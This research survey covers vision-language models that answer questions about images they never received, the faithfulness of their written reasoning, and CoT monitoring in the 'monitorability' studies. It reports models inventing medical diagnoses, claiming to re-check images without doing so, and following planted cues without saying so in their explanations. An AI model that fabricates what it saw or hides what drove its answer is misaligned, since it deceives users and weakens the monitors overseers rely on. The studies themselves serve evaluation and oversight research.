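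These rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge counts any confident answer as a mirage, even one that describes nothing. When Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the same judging prompt on a smaller model in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. But many of the questions in that study came with a real image of the wrong thing, and the judge also counted accurate descriptions of those images as mirages, an error that can't occur when there is no image.

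Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but the model named a disease more often than those two combined. It often diagnosed heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma. The researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the results show what it invents when pressed to answer, not how often a failed upload would lead to a false diagnosis.

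### Why a model answers anyway

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer to a question about an image. A model that ignores images pays a penalty equal to the information they add:

extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 90% likely, and the image determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds 0.47 bits to the model's average loss per question. If the wording makes one answer 99% likely, ignoring the image adds only 0.08 bits, so training does little to make the model use the image.

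Training also rarely includes questions with missing images, so the model never learns how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. This would also explain the skew towards disease, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something notable.

One of their experiments supports the point about training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 44.7% on questions with a blank or wrong image. After extra training only on questions with the correct image, the rate rose to 96.4%. When the training also included blank images with instructions to decline, the rate fell to zero on blank images but was still 91.6% on wrong ones. The model had learned to recognise blank images without learning to check whether an image supported its answer.

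### Tests of newer models

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each question appeared four times, once with its own image, twice with unrelated images and once with a blank one. The reported mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0% are shares of all inputs, including the quarter with the correct image, so they are not comparable with Asadi and colleagues' rates. Multiplying them by 4/3 shows that the models accepted 76 to 100% of the blank or unrelated images.

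The prompt strongly affects how often models decline to answer questions that lack the necessary evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made exam questions unanswerable, for instance by masking the relevant part of a picture. Under a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 1.2% of these questions and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, the figures rose to 26.6% and 39.0%. The models could evidently detect in some cases that evidence was missing, but they seldom reported it unless the prompt asked about their confidence.

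The most recent models differ widely. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory science and put them to 28 models. Only 9.2% of the responses pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer. Results for five of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer |
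| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6 | 20.9 | 3.0 |

OpenAI's models have improved quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol withheld an answer only 15.0% of the time. The other 90.8% of responses were not all mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer and Han and colleagues counted a guess as an answer even if the model noted that the image was missing.

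### How much of a score survives without images

To find out how far benchmark results depend on images, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without the images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the first accuracy to the second, is about 71%. Asadi and colleagues report that four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks without the images.

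They also state that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every case, which would put every mirage score above 50%. Their own counts don't quite agree. Three of the benchmarks have published counts, which give these scores in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 71 | 71 | 47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 67 | 75 | 49 |
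| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63 | 73 | 55 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly with the images than without them on two of the three benchmarks. These counts may come from a different run than the headline result.

Mirage scores also include lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question has five options, guessing scores 20%, and subtracting this from the accuracies with and without images lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score from 71% to 57%. Guessing has a larger effect on VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with images could guess at random without them and still get a mirage score of 67%.

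Luck doesn't fully explain models' accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues reran GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. They infer that a model behaving as if it has an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told the image is missing. That may be right, but they tested only one model, and the added instruction may have changed its answers in other ways, as Javadov and colleagues' report prompt did. Familiarity with the benchmarks probably helps too, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

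### A text-only model that explains X-rays

In their most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it outscored all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations describing what the X-rays supposedly showed, and Asadi and colleagues found some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

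The way ReXVQA was made helps to explain this. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *ReXVQA* that GPT-4o wrote the questions, answer options and explanations from radiologists' reports, without access to the X-rays. A model trained on enough of these questions can learn which kinds of option GPT-4o tends to make correct and how GPT-4o explains an answer. Asadi and colleagues' model was imitating another language model, although they call the reference explanations human-written.

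The comparison also favoured the text-only model, which had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, while its competitors presumably had not. The human scores probably come from Pal and colleagues' study, which tested three trainee radiologists on 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.3%. The result is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about anyone's ability to read X-rays.

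The comparison was uneven, but that doesn't matter for modality reports, because a model that could not receive images still wrote convincing accounts of what an image showed. Fluent, specific visual language is therefore not evidence that a model used an image, even when its answer is correct.

### Success without an image does not mean a supplied image was ignored

As in any removal test, a model may rely on the question just because the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

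Images often do affect models' answers. When Han and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of all 28 models fell, by 14.5 percentage points on average. Part of GPT-6 Astra's drop came from questions it declined to answer, which counted as wrong. Gemini 4 Argon almost never declined to answer because an image was missing, but its accuracy fell by 23.5 points. The effect depends heavily on the subject. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the accuracy gained from images ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains.

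Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for repairing benchmarks called B-Clean. It first tests all the models being compared on the questions without their images, deletes each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then tests the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, it deleted 74 to 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The share of questions that gave away their answers may be smaller, because models can also guess correctly. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them.

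On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8%. Neither had answered any of these questions correctly without the images, so the images must have contributed to most of those answers. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored only 15.4 to 23.2%, about what they would get by guessing. There is little sign that the microscopy images helped, though the questions may be too hard for the models.

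### Looking for mirages when an image is present

Even when a model has the image, it might still answer from the question alone or from an imagined picture. Its output would look the same as if it had used the image, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes its inputs (*Mirage Probes*).

To get labelled examples, the researchers first ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response the model gave with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer without it. They discarded cases where the model confidently gave a different answer or description without the image.

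These labels are only a proxy because they record what a model does without the image, which can differ from what it does with one, as the B-Clean results show. A model that read an X-ray correctly is still labeled "mirage-like" if it would have guessed the same answer in similar words without it.

A classifier trained on such labels might simply learn which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, and these two responses to the same image formed a contrastive pair. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. One kind used the activations with the image present. Another used the difference between the activations with and without the image. For comparison, a third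 classifier used only the words of the response. Guessing would score 50%, and the accuracies in percent were:

| Model and benchmark | Activations with the image | Difference in activations | Words only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
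| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

The difference probe's figures are the highest but the least informative. The probe compares activations with and without the image, and the labels come from comparing responses under the same two conditions, so it may largely be recovering how the researchers assigned the labels. The probes that used only activations recorded with the image present are a fairer test. They beat the word-based classifier by about 13 points on VQA-RAD but by only 1 to 12 points elsewhere, and the Ovis result on MedXpertQA is based on 18 contrastive examples.

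Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the probes worked better on VQA-RAD because its mirages are mostly of one type. They distinguish "textual biases", where the model answers from the wording of the question, from "spurious images", where it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. VQA-RAD questions are short and reveal little, so they should mostly produce spurious images. The other benchmarks would produce a mix of the two, which is harder for a single probe to detect.

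To support this, they measured how much a question's text helps the model find the correct answer:

Prior Harnessing Index = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the text of VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely. These averages fit the proposal, but they don't show that the model formed a false picture. The benchmarks also differ in format, which could affect how well the probes work. Sorting the questions by whether they appeared to need an image did not make mirages easier to detect. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the split as a hypothesis and have not tested it causally. A causal test would alter the supposed false picture inside the model and check whether the answer changed.

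### Swapping the image when a model says it will look again

Models that write long chains of thought often include phrases such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models actually look at the image again when they write this. They let a model reason about one image, added a sentence to its reasoning saying that it would check the image again, and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. The model then continued from its earlier reasoning. If it re-examined the image, it should have corrected its answer.

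The test used 800 pairs of images, mostly diagrams and charts from mathematics and academic benchmarks, and 15 open-weight models. Closed models don't allow this kind of intervention. Shi and colleagues also tried a version in which the user asked for the check in a new message. For the models they tested both ways, accuracy on the replacement image was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Replacement image from the start | Swap after the model's own "let me check" | Swap with a user's request to check |
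| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The "Thinking" versions, trained to reason at length, did worse after the swap than the ordinary ones. ERNIE-4.5-VL Thinking had the largest drop, from 79.9% to 19.6%. Swapping the image where the Thinking models had written such a phrase themselves gave almost the same results, so the added sentence did not cause the drop. Models corrected themselves less often when they kept more of their earlier reasoning.

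The user's request restored most of the lost accuracy, so the models could read the new image. Shi and colleagues conclude that saying it will check doesn't make a model look closely enough. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In one layer of the largest Thinking model, attention to the image rose about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own statement that it would check.

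Much of that difference, however, comes from different starting points. In that layer, attention rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own phrase and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. In another layer, it ended at almost the same level in both cases (1.20 and 1.21). So the model did attend more to the image after its own phrase, and it may have failed because it gave more weight to its earlier reasoning than to the image. That would be sensible in ordinary use, where the image doesn't change partway through.

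Doubling the attention weights on the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking's accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. Too little attention to the image therefore seems to be part of the cause, but accuracy was still well below the 76.0% the model reached when it had the replacement image from the start.

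## What a reader can learn from the written reasoning

Shi and colleagues swapped the image themselves, so they could tell when a model claimed to look again but hadn't. A doctor or a customer usually has only the model's text. For them, the written reasoning is useful if it reveals which input decided the answer, or if it helps predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. It may do one without the other. An engineer might gather from the reasoning that the wristband model acted on the typed note, but still be unable to predict what it would do if the note were milder.

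### Answers that come before the reasoning

How much the reasoning can reveal depends partly on whether it helped produce the answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 18 vision-language models from the Qwen and InternVL families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), and six were reasoning-trained (trained to write out longer reasoning before answering). The researchers cut each chain of thought short after every step, made the model answer immediately, and found the earliest step after which its answer never changed. Step 0 is the model's answer before it writes any reasoning.

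On tests of mathematics, physics and school science, the models often reached their final answer at step 0 or within the first few steps. After that, the reasoning mostly raised their confidence in it, whether it was right or wrong. For four models with about 8 billion parameters and no limit on the length of their reasoning, the average step of commitment was:

| Model | When the final answer was right | When it was wrong |
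| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 4.78 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking mode | 2.00 | 2.31 |

If a model already had its answer at step 0, a sentence at step 4 can't have produced it. The written reasoning is then a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer. The explanation can still be true, since the model may have read an angle correctly at step 0 and then described that same angle as its reason.

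Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call this pattern inertia, a term that fits the instruction-tuned models better than the reasoning-trained ones. They compared two Qwen models' answers before and after reasoning on 436 math problems with diagrams. One version of each problem had its full text in the prompt, and another had everything in the image.

| Qwen3-VL-8B model and version | Right before reasoning | Right after reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
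| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct, full text | 62% | 78% | 59% | 11% |
| Instruct, image only | 35% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| Thinking, full text | 29% | 70% | 60% | 4% |
| Thinking, image only | 25% | 58% | 49% | 15% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the Thinking model began at or near chance and most of its accuracy came from reasoning. However, such a model has little practice at answering without reasoning, so its first answers may understate what it had already taken from the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues define net gain as the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers spoiled. They write that instruction-tuned models gain most from reasoning when all the information is in the image. But in the counts for this Instruct model, the net gain is smaller with the image only (0.21) than with the full text (0.48).

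One of their examples shows how an early mistake appears to someone reading the reasoning. Two lines cross, one angle measures 50 degrees, and the question asks for another. The diagram shows that the two angles are opposite each other and therefore equal. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking chose 50 degrees before it wrote anything, but it had switched to 130 by the end of a first step that only restated the problem. It then explained that the two angles lie side by side on a straight line. This may well be the model's real reason, but a reader needs the diagram to see that it is wrong, because the argument looks flawless without it.

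### A cue in the text and a problem in the picture

To test whether a reader can tell which input decided an answer, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues planted cues, as Turpin's team had, but used only the problems shown entirely in the image. The prompt's text contained nothing about the mathematics except one misleading cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had given the answer as B, so if the model switched to B, the text was the cause.

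They ran each problem ten times with the cue and ten times without, and kept the problems that a model got right more than half the time without it. The total effect is the change in how often the model picks the cued answer:

total effect = P(cued answer, with the cue) − P(cued answer, without the cue)

If a model picks B in 6 of 10 runs with the cue and in 1 of 10 without it, the total effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. About one of the six B answers would probably have come up anyway, so the cue accounts for roughly five. Nobody can tell which five, so the scoring adjusts the expected detection rate to allow for this.

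The professor's opinion influenced the models more than a user's guess did. A line of debugging output that hinted at the rewarded answer had the weakest effect, and in most models the effect was too weak for the researchers to score the reading that followed.

A second model, the monitor, then read each chain of thought. In one version of the task, the monitor was given the cue and judged whether it had influenced the answer. In the other, the monitor was not told about any cue and judged whether the first model had relied on the image. The second version is much closer to a real reader's position, because nobody tells a doctor which sentence in the file might have misled the system.

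The monitorability score, which Guan and colleagues devised for text-only models, combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it leaves alone. The score is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

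The test covered four models, two instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters) and two reasoning-trained (Qwen3-VL Thinking with 8 and 32 billion). The reasoning-trained models mentioned the cue more often, so the monitor given information about the cue did well on them. The monitor without that information did worse because it tended to treat their long, orderly discussion of the diagram as the basis of the answer. The pattern reversed for the instruction-tuned models. They rarely mentioned the cue, but their short reasoning often failed to support their answers, and the monitor without information about the cue treated that as a sign that the answers hadn't come from the image.

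The published example from the 7-billion-parameter model is typical of this. The cue pointed to 90 degrees. The model calculated 55 degrees from the diagram, noted that this wasn't an option, and answered 90. The monitor that was given the cue found no mention of it and judged that the model had ignored it. The other monitor correctly judged that the answer didn't come from the image.

That success may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers had kept only problems that the model usually solved, so a broken derivation was a good sign of interference. Without that filter, a weak model will often write a broken derivation because it can't solve the problem, and a monitor that looks for broken derivations would wrongly attribute these failures to the text.

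The example from the reasoning-trained side is less convincing as a case of hidden influence. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from the diagram. It then noted that the professor had given a different answer, rechecked its calculation, and found it correct, but gave the professor's answer because it interpreted its instructions as requiring this. All of these steps appear in its written reasoning. The monitor missed the decisive sentences in this long text and judged the answer to be visually grounded, although it had been instructed to decide otherwise when a model abandons its reading of the image. A person would probably have noticed the switch to the professor's answer.

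Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tried other monitors. InternVL3-38B was worse than the original monitor at judging reliance on the image for every model. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original, but they tested it with only one cue and two of the models. A frontier model might read more carefully, so these results give only a rough lower limit on what a good reader could recover.

Both instruction-tuned models also belong to an older Qwen generation than the reasoning-trained ones, so either the training or the generation could explain the split. The instruction-tuned models mentioned the cue more when the researchers removed the chat template, the standard markup that formats text as a conversation. The researchers suspect that training for good conduct makes models less likely to disclose that they used such a cue.

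They also moved the cue into the image as written words. Most cues were about as influential and as easy to detect there as in the text. The exception was the debugging line, whose effect had been too weak to score in most models when it appeared as text but was measurable in the image. As with the titles on film posters, a report that "the image" decided such an answer would be true but useless, because it wouldn't separate the written words from the rest of the picture.

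### Image cues that models leave out

The cues in that experiment were statements a model can easily quote. Balasubramanian and colleagues included subtler ones. They made two versions of each of 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photo was nearer the camera, one with a cue towards the right answer and one with a cue towards the wrong one. In the text, the cue was a hint, an asterisk beside an option, or the order of the options. In the image, it was a written hint, a thicker box, or the left-right position of the objects. When a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 judged from the reasoning whether the model had acknowledged relying on the cue.

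Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acknowledged cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. Even these reasoning models acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned position or the thickness of a box. Some of o4-mini's acknowledgments may be missing from the count because OpenAI supplied only a summary of its reasoning.

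Some models' written reasoning pointed to the right answer and then abruptly switched to the other one. One explanation described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can treat such an inconsistency as a warning even when the explanation never mentions the cue, as the monitor did with the 55-degree answer. These inconsistencies were less common with image cues, where readers need the warning most.

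Another of the experiments complicates the conclusion that models describe text accurately and images badly. Balasubramanian and colleagues gave 12 models two sets of pictures, each with a natural shortcut in the image itself. In one set, the models had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually indicated the answer. In the other, they had to say whether a celebrity was blond, and the person's gender was a clue because more of the blond celebrities were women.

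| | Bird background | Gender as a clue to hair colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate at which models acknowledged relying on it | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0 in 11 models, 0.01 in the other |
| Accuracy gained when the shortcut pointed the right way | 7 to 64 points | −4 to 10 points |

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models' explanations include a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on. It is reasonable to use habitat to identify a water bird, but not gender to identify blond hair. That would also explain why the explanations include a hint the model followed but not its preference for the object on the left.

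The second row of the table makes the zeros for gender weaker evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. Gender typically changed the models' accuracy by about 5 points, so even fully accurate explanations would have cited it only occasionally. The explanations may also overstate the background's influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged relying on the background at a rate of 0.70, but its accuracy was only 7 points lower when the background was misleading. If that rate covers all of its explanations, it often cited a background that made no difference to its answer. Many models also mentioned gender in their reasoning about hair without presenting it as a reason, so counting uses of the word would have been misleading.

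A reader who has the image and the answer can check some properties of an explanation, and training can improve those without improving the rest. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained small VLMs on written reasons why an image would or wouldn't persuade people of a message. The models' explanations then matched the images and verdicts better, but this traded off against how much the verdict changed when the researchers altered the visual evidence an explanation cited. A reader would have noticed the better match, but the trade-off can be detected only by editing the image.

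Reading also can't help when a model doesn't write its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from an earlier limit of about 6 minutes.

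### Predicting what the model will do next

A reader who can't identify the deciding input may still learn something from an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on short written records with no images or sensor signals. A typical record describes a patient's age, chest pain and blood pressure, and the model has to predict whether the patient has heart disease.

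For each record, the researchers found another real one that differed in at most two details. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first record, the model's answer to it and the second record, and predicted the model's answer to the second. It did this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

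normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 81% with it, the normalized gain is 0.11 / 0.30, or 37%.

Every model's explanations helped observers on average, removing between 11.0 and 36.5% of their mistakes across the 18 models. The reduction varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on records about diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, and for some models on some subjects it was indistinguishable from zero. Explanations couldn't have removed every mistake, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency capped the reduction at 77.8%, well above the 35.6% that its explanations achieved.

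Mayne and colleagues classed about 6 to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Gender had evidently influenced the decision, but the explanation did not mention it.

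Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped simply because they were sensible remarks about the case. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Observers did slightly better with the model's own explanation in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

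However, the observers could have gotten most of what they learned from a capable model with no access to the one that made the decision. In the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and another model's gave 31.7%. Across the five families, another model's explanations gave 88 to 95% of the gain from the model's own. What the observers learned may still have been true, since models trained on similar text probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But in the wristband example, the model acted on the note and its explanation cited the pulse of 140. An outside model asked to explain the alarm would have cited the pulse too.

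### Rules that models state and then break

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made line drawings of familiar objects and plain shapes, and coloured between 0 and 100% of each one. They asked five VLMs to name the colour of the object in the drawing and to state an exact rule for what share of an object must be red before it counts as red. A model that sets the threshold at 50% should answer "white" when 30% of the apple is red.

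The models often broke the rules they had stated. GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a well-known colour. In one case, it set a threshold of 50%, wrote that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". The 60% figure seems to describe the worst levels of colouring rather than the average, since Nemitz and colleagues also report a low point of about 40% adherence for this model. Four of the five models named a colour for 15 to 25% of the drawings that had no colour, while the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

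Models seem to break their stated rules mainly because of what they have learned about the object. When the amount of visible colour was the same, all five models followed their rules less often for familiar objects in their usual colour than for plain shapes. The difference was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the other four. A model that has learned that apples are red apparently tends to answer "red" regardless of the threshold it has stated.

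Nemitz and colleagues add that inaccurate perception can't be the whole explanation, because the models could estimate how much of a drawing was coloured. This holds for GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, but the other three models tended to overestimate, so they could have followed their rule and still answered "red" too soon.

The stated rules were also unstable. When a model could see the drawing while stating its threshold, it gave a higher threshold for drawings with more colour. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold rose from 30% for an uncoloured object to over 60% for a fully coloured one. The stated rule therefore partly describes the picture the model is looking at, and a reader can't rely on it for the next picture.

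The paper's title says that humans do better, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, the 173 people in the study said an object needed to be 60% coloured if asked beforehand, or 52% if asked afterwards, but they actually switched at about 33% and 26%. In the ambiguous middle range, they followed their stated thresholds around 30% of the time, which is no better than most of the models. Nemitz and colleagues call them faithful because more than 80% of their answers fitted thresholds inferred from those same answers, a standard that nearly any consistent judge would meet. The researchers attribute the mismatch to people's known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, but the overestimate they cite is 10 to 20%, and the gap here is about 26 points. Unlike the models, people treated apples and pentagons alike, which is firmer evidence of a difference.

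### How both results can be true

Explanations can help an observer predict a model's answers on average even when the model breaks many of the rules they state. Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations. Reading them corrects 18 mistakes but makes 7 correct predictions wrong, for a total of 81 correct. That is a net gain of 11 out of a possible 30, or a normalized gain of 37%, about the best that Mayne and colleagues found.

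Predictions in the two studies also require different degrees of precision. To predict an answer about a second patient, an observer mainly has to know which details matter and in which direction. The colour test requires an exact threshold, and eight of its 13 levels of colouring are at or below 55%, the range where answers diverge most. Above 55%, the models called nearly every object coloured. A reader who believed GPT-5-mini's 50% rule would have predicted its answers correctly for drawings above 55% but incorrectly for apples that were only slightly red.

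The patient records and the drawings also differ in whether a model's general knowledge supports its explanation, and this is probably the most important difference for modality reports. With the patient records, the model has learned that high blood sugar goes with diabetes, so it answers accordingly and gives the usual reason. With the drawings, general knowledge conflicts with the stated rule, and the model often follows that knowledge instead. This would explain why explanations work well on diabetes and why models follow their rules better for shapes, though nobody has tested it directly. If it's right, a report is most reliable when every input supports the usual explanation, and least reliable when inputs conflict, as when the scan and the note disagree or the wearer's claim contradicts the sensors.

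Mayne and colleagues' method could test whether an explanation reflects the inputs a model used when there are several. For example, an observer would read the model's explanation of an X-ray diagnosis and predict what the model would answer if the X-ray were blanked out. Models did badly when Javadov and colleagues asked them to make such predictions about their own answers, but an observer with the explanation might do better or worse.

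### Do the tests suit the explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that current faithfulness tests can settle whether a model's explanation reflects the inputs it used. They call models' self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, and argue that language models violate the assumptions behind the usual tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so one run proves little. Removing a comma can change an answer, so when an edit changes the answer, the content it removed may not be the reason. A model may also keep its answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on what it learned in training.

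They deliberately leave out this section's two tests, prediction by observers and monitoring, because they say both derive from faithfulness and plausibility. The objections still apply to both tests, and the studies answer some objections better than others. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues ran every problem ten times with and without the cue, and Mayne and colleagues calculated how far inconsistency limits prediction. The patient records were real, but a third of a red apple on a white outline is the kind of artificial input that Herrewijnen and colleagues distrust.

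Their objection about removed words points to a well-known limit of removal tests. They concede that an unchanged answer can also indicate an unfaithful explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process behind its answers, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. Models' own explanations had a small advantage over those of outsiders, which is some evidence against the strong form of this claim. The advantage appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which write no private reasoning to copy from.

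Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend paying more attention to whether an explanation helps people decide and act, for instance by laying out the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leaving the choice to the doctor. How the model reached its own view matters less for that use, since a doctor can weigh an argument on its merits. But if the explanation cites a shadow on the scan, the shadow still has to be there, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

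## Whether stated reasons drive the action in driving models

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs) because they produce movement as well as text, write a reason and then plan the car's path. An unfaithful reason can hide what the car is responding to. When a VLA writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, for example, a safety engineer needs to know whether it would have slowed on an empty road.

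### How a reason and a path can have different causes

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a typical vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a route instruction. The model writes a short reason that links a driving decision to its causes, such as stopping because of a stop sign, and plans the car's path for about the next six seconds.

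Kim, Son and colleagues explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) that the later Alpamayo-1.5 uses two networks. A vision-language model reads the inputs and writes the reason. An "action expert" then takes ten steps to turn random noise into a path, using what the first network has computed for the images, the past motion, the prompt and the reason. The path can therefore depend on the reason, but it can also come directly from the other inputs. In some other designs, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

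Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each part of Alpamayo-1.5's vision-language model matters for writing the reason and for planning the path. The rankings for the two tasks largely agreed in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers and diverged after that. Even where the model was processing the words of the reason, the parts that mattered for continuing the sentence often differed from those that mattered for the path. Good reasons and good paths therefore depend partly on different parts of the model, though the reason may still affect the path.

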